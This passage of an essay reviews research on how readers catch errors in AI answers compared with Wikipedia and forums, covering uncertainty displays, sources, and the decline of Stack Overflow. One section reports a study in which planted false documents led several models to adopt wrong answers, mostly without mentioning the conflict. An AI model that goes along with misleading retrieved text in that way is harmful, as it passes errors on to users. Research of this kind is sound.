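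Google is more likely to show a summary for a question or a long search, and people might click less after those searches anyway. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, allowed for this and for each person's habits, and still found fewer clicks on pages with summaries. They don't claim that the summaries caused the difference. They also had to repeat the March searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so some people may have originally seen something different.

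*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) examines browsing records from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. About 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Nearly three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT made no such visit in the ten months. Many of those sessions wouldn't have needed one, since people also use ChatGPT for tasks like drafting letters, and not every answer involved a web search.

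These studies measure different things, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, they give no reason to think Wikipedia's readers are more careful than people who use AI. If anything, Wikipedia's readers click references less often than Google's users click sources in AI summaries.

Counting clicks on a chatbot's links also misses a lot of checking. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, set up to be wrong half the time. A browser extension recorded the pages people opened. On any one question, 36% to 38% of people opened no other page, and the rest looked elsewhere. Most people who wanted to check an answer ran their own search, and only 1% of the ordinary web pages participants visited were ones the chatbot had linked.

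This is far more checking than the browsing records suggest, partly because the experiment encouraged it. There was a search button under the chatbot, participants earned a little extra for each question, and they knew that the extension was recording them. Checking was a habit that some people had and others didn't. Across the six questions, 82 people opened ordinary web pages every time and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots opened fewer, and whether the chatbot was wrong made no detectable difference.

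Opening more ordinary web pages did not make people more accurate either. The researchers had picked questions on which websites mislead, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The answer is Colombia, but the chatbot said Venezuela, and a Wikipedia article also ranked Venezuela above Colombia. Someone who checked that article would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

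### Missing errors while looking for them

People miss many errors even when asked to look for them. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and found incorrect information in 52% of its answers. When they asked 12 programmers to compare some of these answers with human ones, the programmers failed to identify the wrong answers 39% of the time.

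The 12 participants were better placed to catch errors than an ordinary user, because they knew they were judging correctness, had a human answer beside ChatGPT's, and could run the code or search the web. Seven said that ChatGPT's clear and apparently logical explanations had misled them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between knowing the topic and catching the error, but with so few participants they could easily have missed one.

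Those figures are out of date. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro answered 93.7% of news questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 85.0%. Yazan and colleagues wanted questions that chatbots would get wrong, so they started with ones that earlier models had failed, and found that current models could answer most of them.

A lower error rate can easily make up for less careful reading. If 52 answers in 100 contain an error and users miss 39% of these, they accept about 20 bad answers. If only six in 100 are wrong, users accept at most six, even if they miss every error. The comparison is rough because the first error rate is for programming questions and the second is for news questions, and because Kabir and colleagues counted an answer as incorrect if any statement in it was. But only a very large difference in difficulty would reverse the result.

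Readers can't tell whether an answer is wrong from whether it includes links. In the news test, GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its responses and Gemini 3 Pro in 84.7%, although Gemini was more accurate. Across the six models tested, how often a model cited sources was not significantly related to how often it was right.

### Whether people catch the errors that remain

As models improve, the obvious mistakes tend to disappear first, and the rest may be harder to see. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied these harder-to-see errors by giving 36 programmers six tasks each with a coding agent, an AI program that writes and changes code by itself. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed an automatic test and a comment explained why. In the other two, it passed the tests but broke a written requirement or failed in an unusual case.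 The researchers had warned all the programmers that the tests covered only basic functions.

The programmers missed 43 (61%) of the 71 hidden defects for which there were results. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one. The time they spent was a better indicator of whether they had caught the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they had and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they hadn't.

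Programming experience helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Programmers seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a failed test, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the exact figures mean little, but a single good result could plausibly be enough to make people relax.

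If so, errors that turn up once in 50 answers should be even harder to catch. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a "prevalence effect" in tasks such as looking for abnormal blood cells. When the cells are rare, people are more likely to say there are none, and they miss a larger share of those present. Asking several people doesn't fully solve the problem, because they have all got used to the same low rate. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment can't show whether this happens with AI agents, since four of the six tasks contained a defect. A proper test would need dozens of correct tasks for every defective one, which would be expensive to run and tedious for the programmers.

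Suspecting that an answer is wrong doesn't help readers much unless they notice the specific error. In the experiment described in *Is That Clear?* (2026), people said they had noticed the planted error in 40% to 50% of faulty AI responses. The rate varied with whether the AI had first asked them clarifying questions, but that difference could be due to chance. Those who noticed the error agreed with the faulty paragraph only 24% of the time, compared with 90% for those who merely suspected that something was wrong and 92% for those who noticed nothing.

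People may also do badly on the questions where an AI most needs their help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model got 76 of them wrong, and people who saw its output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

### A few checkers and a shared page

Wikipedia's defenders have a good reply to most of this, which is that few readers need to check the opening date of the Kelder Bridge, because one who does can correct it for everyone who comes later.

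Suppose 10,000 people look up a date one after another, the source starts out wrong, and each person who sees the error has the same chance of noticing it. On a shared page, the first to notice corrects it at once, and later readers see the right date. In the worst case, an assistant gives all 10,000 the wrong date in private conversations, so those who notice help only themselves.

| Chance that a reader notices | Readers misled by the shared page | Users misled by private answers |
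|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 6,300 | 9,999 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | 9,990 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 9,900 |
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 9,000 |

If each reader has a probability q of noticing an error, and the first to notice it fixes it, a shared page misleads about (1 − q)/q people on average, provided enough people read it. Later readers see the corrected page. Private answers mislead a fraction 1 − q of all users, so the number misled grows with every new user. If one Wikipedia reader in 1,000 notices the error, the page misleads about 1,000 people. An assistant with 10,000 users would mislead as few only if nine in ten of them noticed the error. Nothing in the experiments suggests that users notice errors nearly that often.

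An assistant can still mislead fewer people than a shared page by making fewer errors. If it gave the wrong date to 5% of the 10,000 users and none of them noticed, it would mislead about 500 people, half as many as the shared page in the second row.

The argument for the shared page also depends on pages having enough readers. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025) reports more than 14 million clicks on Wikipedia's references in one month of 2019, so even a tiny click rate produces many possible checkers. But they are spread unevenly across articles. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that about 83% of the articles opened that month had fewer than 300 views. In an article with 30 views a month, an error that one reader in 1,000 would notice goes unnoticed for almost three years on average.

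Readers also differ in what they can notice. A thousand tourists might read the bridge article without doubting the date, while a local historian would see the mistake immediately. This may be why articles with more editors weren't repaired faster in the study of retracted papers. A few checkers protect everyone only if at least one can recognise the error and is willing to fix it.

Even the historian's check of a private answer is hard to pass on to other users. ChatGPT's answers vary, as Kabir and colleagues also note, so the next user may read a different answer from the one the historian checked.

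An assistant that retrieves Wikipedia articles gets some of the benefit of the people who check them. Pew Research Center found that Google's AI summaries cited Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit most often. But if the assistant misreads a correct article, a historian who notices the mistake has nothing to correct on Wikipedia.

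## Whether showing uncertainty or disagreement helps users

An assistant could show uncertainty about its answers before anyone complains. Most designs for this imitate something that forums and wikis already have.

| What the assistant shows | Crowd feature it imitates |
|---|---|
| Its confidence, in words or numbers | The score beside a forum answer |
| Highlighted doubtful words | A "citation needed" tag on one sentence |
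| Several answers side by side | Competing replies to a question |
| Sources, including ones that conflict | Footnotes, and talk-page arguments about them |
| An objection written by a model | A critical comment under an answer |

All five are meant to reduce overreliance, which means accepting wrong AI answers. They can also make people reject correct ones, so a fair test has to count both kinds of error.

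### What a warning is worth

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong, and marks 20 of them with a warning, including 7 of the wrong ones. A user who checks the 20 marked answers finds 7 errors, compared with an average of 2 from checking 20 at random. The user can also trust the unmarked answers more, because only 3 of those 80 are wrong (3.75%, compared with 10% of all 100).

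But a user who has no time to check and disbelieves every marked answer rejects 13 right answers to avoid 7 wrong ones.

If 10 of 100 answers were wrong, an uninformative warning might mark 20 of the 100 at random. Checking those 20 would find 2 errors on average, the same as checking any 20 without a warning. The other 80 would still contain about 8 errors, so they would be no safer than before, though the user might think they were. Disbelieving every marked answer would mean rejecting about 18 right answers to avoid 2 wrong ones.

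Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that developers should make it a primary target, but good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful warning. If an assistant labelled 100 answers "90% sure" and 90 were right, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the label wouldn't help anyone find the ten errors. The assistant would lack what *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calls discrimination, the ability to tell which answers are wrong.

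Researchers often measure discrimination by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The warning in the example has an AUC of about 0.78, counting ties as half. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust*, models' confidence scores usually reach 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. That is good enough for a warning but not for silently withholding doubtful answers. In the paper's example, a model has to discard more than half of its valid answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

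### Confidence in words

Users don't see much of the information in a model's probabilities. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read models' answers to exam and trivia questions and estimate the probability that each was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, people's estimates had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own probabilities. In the example above, people with that skill would find fewer than four of the ten errors by picking 20 answers to check.

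Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right from wrong. People trusted answers containing "I am not sure" much less than those containing "I am somewhat sure". In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". People understand these phrases well, but they can't use them to decide which answers to rely on if an assistant sounds certain about everything.

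Steyvers and colleagues found that people judged more accurately whether answers were correct when the wording matched the model's probability. They found this by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match, and didn't test it on new readers. Even then, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. Most participants didn't know the subjects, and when they overruled the model they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A user who learns that 1931 is a doubtful date for the Kelder Bridge still has to find out the correct date.

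In another experiment, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them look things up. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half the questions. For one group, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". This group agreed with the system 74.8% of the time and got 72.8% of the questions right. People who saw AI answers with no expressions of doubt agreed 80.9% of the time and got 63.9% right. People who saw no AI answers got 74.2% right.

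The researchers had assigned the doubts at random, so the doubts gave no information about whether an answer was right. A second group saw impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The table shows how often people gave the right answer, depending on whether the system was right and whether it expressed doubt.

| Wording and system's answer | No doubt expressed | Doubt expressed |
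|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure", system right | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| "I'm not sure", system wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| "It's not clear", system right | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| "It's not clear", system wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% |

For every 100 wrong answers, "I'm not sure" led people to correct about 8.4 more. For every 100 right answers, it led them to lose 3.0. If w is the share of answers that are wrong, the phrase therefore helps when:

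8.4 × w > 3.0 × (1 − w)

Adding the phrase at random corrects more answers than it spoils when more than about 26% of the answers are wrong. Half were wrong here, so even random doubts helped. If only 10% were wrong, adding the phrase to every answer would correct 0.8 errors per 100 answers but lose 2.7 right ones. For the impersonal wording to help, more than 43% of the answers would have to be wrong.

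In the earlier example, seven of the 20 marked answers (35%) were wrong, so "I'm not sure" would do slightly more good than harm. If users reacted like these participants, they would correct about 0.6 more of the seven errors than they would have without the warning, and lose about 0.4 right answers.

This estimate is rough because it rests on small differences from an exploratory analysis, and it may be too low. When the system was wrong and expressed no doubt, people who had seen "I'm not sure" on other answers got 43.6% right, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw it. Seeing some doubts may have made them more careful in general. People might also respond more strongly to a warning that had often proved right. But companies have a reason to avoid the phrase, because it made people less willing to use the system (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for people who never saw it).

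A permanent notice that an assistant can make mistakes applies to every answer, so it can't help a user choose which to check. Research on such notices conflicts. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites a study in which simple, persistent disclaimers were effective. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a randomized trial titled "'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail". It also describes a study of 77 people who worked with a model that gave plausible misinformation. One habit of those who relied on the model too much was to hesitate over a false claim and then accept it.

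### Highlighted words

Some designs colour individual words according to the probability the model gave them, because marking a whole answer as uncertain doesn't show where the problem is. If a model gave "1913" a probability of 0.7, the year would have an uncertainty of 30% and a moderately red background.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared this with two other displays. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw plain answers, while the others saw red highlighting, a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, or a map of the arguments for and against it. Highlighting made people agree with the AI more often than plain answers did. The single score didn't increase agreement, but it made people less confident in their own answers. None of the displays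 reliably improved accuracy.

Agreement may have risen because a few red words make the rest of the text look checked. Another problem is that a word's probability reflects uncertainty about phrasing as well as facts. The model that sometimes wrote "Queens, New York" and sometimes "New York City" for Feynman's birthplace was uncertain between two true statements, so highlighting either one would be a false alarm. A wrong year with a probability of 0.99 would have almost no colour.

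Earlier results were a little more encouraging. *PaperTrail* cites a lab study in which highlighting helped people catch errors, and another in which it reduced overreliance. But in the second study, it often slowed people down and didn't reliably help them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. A "citation needed" tag is probably easier to act on, because the reader knows to look for a source.

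### Several answers side by side

Forum readers can compare rival replies, and an assistant can let users do the same by generating more than one answer. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country had the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants, who couldn't search for the answer, then read one, two or three AI-written passages, some correctly naming the United Kingdom and some naming Germany.

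Passages that disagreed made people think less of the AI's abilities. They also improved people's scores on questions about the content, but only for people who read two passages. When the researchers resampled the data to imitate models with accuracies from 50% to 98%, reading two passages raised these scores at every level, while reading three lowered them at most levels. Three long passages may be too many to compare.

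In the same experiment, 18 of the 19 people who first gave the right country and then saw only wrong passages switched to the wrong one. When one of the three passages supported their correct answer, 11 of 16 switched. A single dissenting passage therefore seems to have kept some people from switching to a wrong answer.

A dissenting passage protected wrong answers about as well as right ones. Of the people who started with the wrong country, 36 of 38 switched when all three passages were right, but only 27 of 38 did when one was wrong. These groups are small, and the researchers couldn't assign people's first answers at random. Still, the benefit depends on how often the dissenting passage is right. If each of three passages independently has a 90% chance of being right, the odd one out will be wrong in nine splits out of ten. Such a split is a good reason to look the answer up rather than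 side with the minority.

### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources have the best results of any of these designs, even though most people don't open them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers and a response from a fictional assistant that was right half the time. The researchers varied whether the responses included an explanation, three links, both or neither, and asked people not to do their own searches.

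| What people saw | Accepted a right answer | Accepted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers by six points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by ten. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of that drop in accepted wrong answers, which is a problem because assistants usually explain their answers.

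Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, but 45 wrote that they had rejected an answer because the sources contradicted it. The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Links would probably help less on the questions Yazan and colleagues chose, where websites repeated the chatbot's mistake.

The questions were also unusually hard. Fewer than half the people in a pilot study could answer each one. This explains why people accepted the bare wrong answers more often than the bare right ones, since the wrong answers must have seemed more plausible.

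Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions helped, but people still accepted most of the answers that their own explanations disproved. None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show how much a contradiction would reduce trust in them.

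### Whether models mention conflicting evidence

In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested whether models mention disagreements between sources. They used five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers chose 86 questions about psychology, economics and health that all five usually answered correctly, and had another model write a believable document supporting a wrong answer to each. They then gave the five models each question with its false document and asked for an answer and a short justification. The study also used questions from two older tests.

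Only about a third of the responses mentioned that the document conflicted with the answer the model gave without it. The models adopted the document's answer more than half the time on every set of questions except one, which used openly absurd evidence. They were misled most on the psychology questions, where they also mentioned conflicts least often. GPT-5.4 mentioned conflicts most often.

Three of the models, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their justification. The reasoning is the working text that a model writes before its answer, and chat products often hide it by default. For these models, a company could show users more disagreement by displaying the reasoning. Claude, however, mentioned conflicts far more often in its justification than in its reasoning.

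Luo and colleagues also put the false documents into realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet or updating a personal blog. The models flagged the least plausible documents in nearly all responses, but the most plausible ones in only about a quarter. Users therefore get the fewest warnings about the errors they are least likely to catch themselves. The models raised the conflict about as often when the stakes were higher.

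The models had no instruction to report conflicts, and a company could add one. But they occasionally reported a conflict when the document was correct, so an instruction that increased warnings might also increase false alarms. The test used a single document that contradicted the model's training. A contradiction between two web pages might be easier for a model to spot, since both pages are in its input.

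### How much disagreement a model can show

A display of competing answers also needs competing answers to draw on. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how varied the claims of 27 systems were on 155 topics. They sent each system 200 differently worded requests about every topic. Another model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and software grouped the claims that meant the same thing. The researchers then calculated a measure that ecologists use for the variety of species:

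diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ × ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of claims in group i, and the sum covers all groups. The result is the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied. If a model dates the Kelder Bridge to 1913 in half its answers and 1931 in the other half, the diversity is 2. A split of 70% to 30% gives 1.84, and a split of 99% to 1% gives 1.06, close to the value of 1 for a single answer.

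Diversity rose over about three years in every model family except Qwen. This rise counts against the common fear that models are becoming more uniform. GPT-5 had the highest average diversity of any model, at 2,621. The top 40 Google results for each topic averaged 3,110, which is 18.7% higher, and the method probably understated Google's lead.

Retrieval made the models' answers substantially more varied. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more. This fits the earlier finding that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes, so a panel of the best models may disagree less than users would hope. For five of eight countries, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia significantly better than they matched the local-language Wikipedia, and the reverse was not true for any country. Several answers from one model could therefore all leave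 out the same local account.

A model that invented a new birthday each time would score very well on diversity, so a high score doesn't show that the answers are accurate. A single user also doesn't see this diversity, because the figures come from 200 requests per topic and most people ask once.

### Objections that nobody holds

A model can also write an objection to an answer, and Villavicencio and colleagues tested something close to this, an argument map. The model split its answer into a central claim and several smaller arguments, labelled each as supporting or attacking the claim, and gave each an uncertainty score. People who saw the map seem to have used it partly as a substitute for checking, since they searched the web and opened links less often than people who saw the plain answer.

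In a preliminary study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again with follow-up prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They changed only three of 47 answers, all from wrong to right. Most of the first answers had been right, so few needed correcting. But people became more confident in 19 tasks and less confident in eight, and these shifts didn't correspond to changes in their answers.

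A different model might find errors that the first one missed, but might also raise a false objection. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* includes debates about ethical questions between three copies of GLM-4.7-Flash. When one copy received a false fact, the group's accuracy fell from 87.7% to 71.9%. When one copy instead received a true and relevant passage, accuracy was 84.2%, and the difference from 87.7% could easily be chance. Only models took part in these debates, but people who don't know the subject could be misled in a similar way.

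An objector on a talk page usually believes the objection, and readers can check the person's other edits to see how often they have been right, but a generated objection has no such record and expresses a view that nobody holds. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, one participant felt confident because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages." Those two passages were paraphrases of the same text, so the second added no evidence. A display with five generated critics could easily lead more users to mistake repetition for additional evidence.

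Staged doubt can still be useful. Kim and colleagues assigned their doubts at random, and Lee and colleagues edited their dissenting passages by hand, but both led some people to avoid errors. Someone who sees two dates for the Kelder Bridge has a reason to look it up, whether or not anyone believes the second date. But users can be misled if they treat the objection itself as evidence, because a model can write a fluent objection to almost anything. If an assistant objected to every answer, including well-established facts such as the shape of the Earth, its objections wouldn't help users tell which answers were doubtful.

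A language model company can more easily supply a track record for its model's warnings than a sincere critic. It could test the warnings and print the result beside each one, for example "35% of answers marked like this were wrong". Few forum commenters can offer such a precise error rate. Users would have to trust the company's figure unless it published the test, and the figure would soon be out of date if the model changed.

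A lasting reply to an objection would be harder for an assistant to reproduce. When an editor answers a mistaken objection on a talk page, the reply stays underneath it, but an assistant may generate the same mistaken objection for the next person who asks.

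## How AI assistants affect the people who correct errors

Wikipedia and forums depend on visitors to notice mistakes and correct them. AI assistants can reduce the number of visitors by answering people's questions elsewhere. They can also help those who still visit by finding errors or drafting corrections.

### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

Programmers asked only 969 questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, took this and the other figures below from the site's public database.

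| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT launched) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The recent counts are a little unreliable. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) used the same database in August and reported 1,076 questions for June, while Cornelißen's later query found 1,705. The database leaves out deleted questions, but deletions can't explain why the later count is higher. By either count, the site gets about 99% fewer new questions than it did at its peak.

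ChatGPT isn't the only possible cause of the decline. The number of questions had nearly halved before it launched, and many users blame moderators who closed questions quickly and were rude to beginners. PPC Land cites research in which 49% of 968 posts by new users were closed, got no response or received a negative score without explanation.

The timing suggests that AI assistants caused most of the decline. Between 2020 and 2022, the yearly number of questions fell by about 15% a year. If it had kept falling at that rate, the site would have had about 58,000 questions in September 2026, or 60 times as many as it got. Rude moderators could explain that difference only if they had become dramatically ruder. The share of developers who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). *Impact of AI Search Summaries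 on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) also cites two 2024 studies, by Burtch and colleagues and by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, that found lower participation and fewer questions on the site after ChatGPT's launch. Both explanations can be partly right, since people leave an unfriendly site more readily once they have an alternative.

At first, assistants mostly replaced routine questions. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes Sharma and Li's analysis of 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023, which used the tags that users attach to each question to identify its topics. After ChatGPT's launch, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or about 10,669 a month. Questions that combined topics in a new way rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. A new combination of tags doesn't always mean a hard question, but volunteers tired of routine questions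 would probably have welcomed this change.

Those figures imply that the site received roughly 43,000 questions with new combinations every month before ChatGPT. In September 2026 it received 969 questions in total, so nearly all the unusual questions must have disappeared too.

Stack Overflow disputes the more pessimistic accounts. In its 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions, but developers also reported asking more advanced questions and using the site to verify AI answers. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company describes this as a change in how people reach the same knowledge. Advanced questions could well make up a larger share of the questions that remain, but that total is very small.

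Which people leave matters more for error correction than how many. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a study by Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland, who followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months. Users with high reputations, who can edit other users' answers without a review, were more likely than others to withdraw. The most trusted of them also wrote safer code than average.

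Fewer new answers also mean fewer new mistakes, so a quiet forum doesn't necessarily have more errors. But Stack Overflow already holds about 36 million answers, and these will keep going out of date. The question counts don't show how many people still comment on or edit these older answers.

### Readers and editors of Wikipedia

Wikipedia has lost far less. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site, reported that human page views had fallen roughly 8% from the same months of the previous year. According to Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise*, the foundation noticed unusually high traffic around May, found that much of it came from bots built to look human, and reclassified the views from March to August. If similar bots were counted as human in 2024, part of the 8% fall would not be real. Bots make up a large part of the traffic,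 with more than 88 billion views in 2025 by Pew Research Center's count.

The foundation blamed social platforms as well as AI search. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan isolated the effect of one AI feature, Google's AI Overviews summaries. Google gave them to all American users in May 2024 but didn't introduce them by default in the European Union until 2025. The researchers therefore compared about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions. Visits from search engines to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French ones, a loss of about 100 million visits a month.

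Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google didn't show a summary for every search, so the effect on searches that did show one was probably larger. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the use of these referrals as a measure. The summaries may not hurt every site. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research in which Reddit communities got more comments, from more people, after exposure to AI Overviews, perhaps because the summaries often link to Reddit.

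The evidence that Wikipedia has lost editors is much weaker. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) compared activity in 12 languages before and after ChatGPT's release. The number of editors changed significantly in only five. ChatGPT was available in two of these, Arabic and Italian, but not in Russian, Uzbek or Vietnamese, so something other than ChatGPT was evidently changing the number of editors in at least some places.

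*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) compared articles with each other, because a total can hide losses on particular subjects. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write its own versions of 2,206 popular, fairly new articles and measured how similar each version was to Wikipedia's. If ChatGPT was replacing Wikipedia, the articles it could imitate best should have lost the most views and edits. In their first six months, these articles lost about 29,000 views and seven edits a month relative to the others. The loss of edits could more easily be due to chance, and articles older than ten months showed no significant effect on edits.

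Activity on the Wikipedia articles that ChatGPT could imitate hardly changed, but it fell relative to other articles, which gained views and edits. Lyu and colleagues warn that contributors may react more slowly than readers, and their data end in November 2023, so Wikipedia could have lost editors since then.

### Finding contradictions with CLAIRE

Even if the number of editors falls, each one might be able to find more errors. Semnani and colleagues call the AI system behind their estimate of contradictions in Wikipedia CLAIRE, and they also turned it into a browser extension for editors. It works in the background on whatever article the editor has open:

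1. It takes a claim from the article and searches the rest of Wikipedia for passages on the same subject.
2. If two people or places have similar names, it gathers enough context to tell them apart. It also looks up explanations of specialised terms, such as the tie-break rules in tennis.
3. It judges whether any passage contradicts the claim, and can search again if what it has learned suggests a better place to look.
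4. It gives the claim a score between 0 and 1 for how likely a contradiction is. The extension highlights the suspicious claims, with an explanation and links to the evidence, and the editor decides what to do.

One contradiction in the paper concerns François de Bourbon-Montpensier, a French nobleman born in 1492, who received the title of Châtellerault in 1515. A table elsewhere on Wikipedia dated the title to the year of his birth. Someone who read only the table would have no reason to doubt it.

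Eight experienced editors each spent 30 minutes looking for contradictions in one article with the CLAIRE extension and no outside search, and 30 minutes on a different article without CLAIRE but with any other tool they liked, including chatbots. They found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight said it made them more confident.

The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The researchers chose articles they already knew contained several contradictions, whereas an editor working through typical articles would spend more of their time on false alarms. Nearly half of CLAIRE's warnings in the random sample were wrong, and on a harder set of examples its AUC was 0.751, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

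The editors also only had to list the contradictions. To repair one, somebody has to find out which article is wrong, and CLAIRE searches only Wikipedia. Finding a contradiction may still take longer than repairing it. Editors repaired citations of retracted papers much faster once a bot had flagged them, and conflicting dates in two articles are harder to spot than a retracted paper.

### Turning comments into repairs

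On Stack Overflow, someone has often already explained an error in a comment that nobody acts on. When a reader pointed out that an answer was obsolete, its author invited them to update it and added, "I honestly would, but I don't have the time." In *Towards Better Answers*, Mai, Gao and colleagues (2024) built a system called SOUP to update answers in response to such comments.

The researchers first labelled 5,000 pairs of comments and later edits by hand, marking which edits had done exactly what the comment asked. A language model trained on most of these labels then picked out 78,317 more good examples, which the researchers used to train a model to rewrite code in response to a comment. In tests, its code exactly matched the human editor's 25.6% of the time, although a different repair can also be correct.

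The researchers then took 50 comments that nobody had acted on and submitted SOUP's edits to Stack Overflow, where reviewers accepted 21 of them (42%). Reviewers accept about 84% of all suggested edits, twice that rate, but rewriting code is harder than correcting spelling, and 42% is a good result for comments that people had ignored. SOUP also uses Code Llama, a much weaker model than current ones.

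In *RAG-Reflect*, Shanto and colleagues did the first part of this job without training a model. Their system looks up three similar cases, asks GPT-4o whether the comment led to the edit, and checks the answer against a set of rules. For posts about Java, 81% of the comment-edit pairs it accepted were real, and it found 74% of the real ones, almost exactly matching SOUP. For Python, it found only 59%. The system needs the finished edit to judge a pair, so it is more useful for collecting examples than for finding comments that still need attention.

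Shanto and colleagues also describe research by Sheikhaei and others on 1,221 comments, about half of which asked for an update. Users dealt with roughly two-thirds of these requests by changing the answer or adding a comment, but more than 30% were still unresolved after a year. A system like SOUP could help most with these unresolved requests.

On X, language models already write some Community Notes, and people's ratings decide which notes appear. The main problem is that most unpublished notes never get enough ratings, and more writers won't solve that. If AI doubled the number of notes and people gave the same number of ratings, each note would get half as many on average. AI could more plausibly save time by drafting the first note within minutes instead of hours, but people would still need several hours to judge it.

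Stack Overflow has gone further with a trial service called Stack Overflow for Agents, where AI agents share knowledge and verify each other's solutions. On Moltbook, agents almost never returned to answer a challenge, which isn't encouraging. But agents can test code by running it, and they had no such test for most of the opinions on Moltbook.

### AI-written text on Wikipedia

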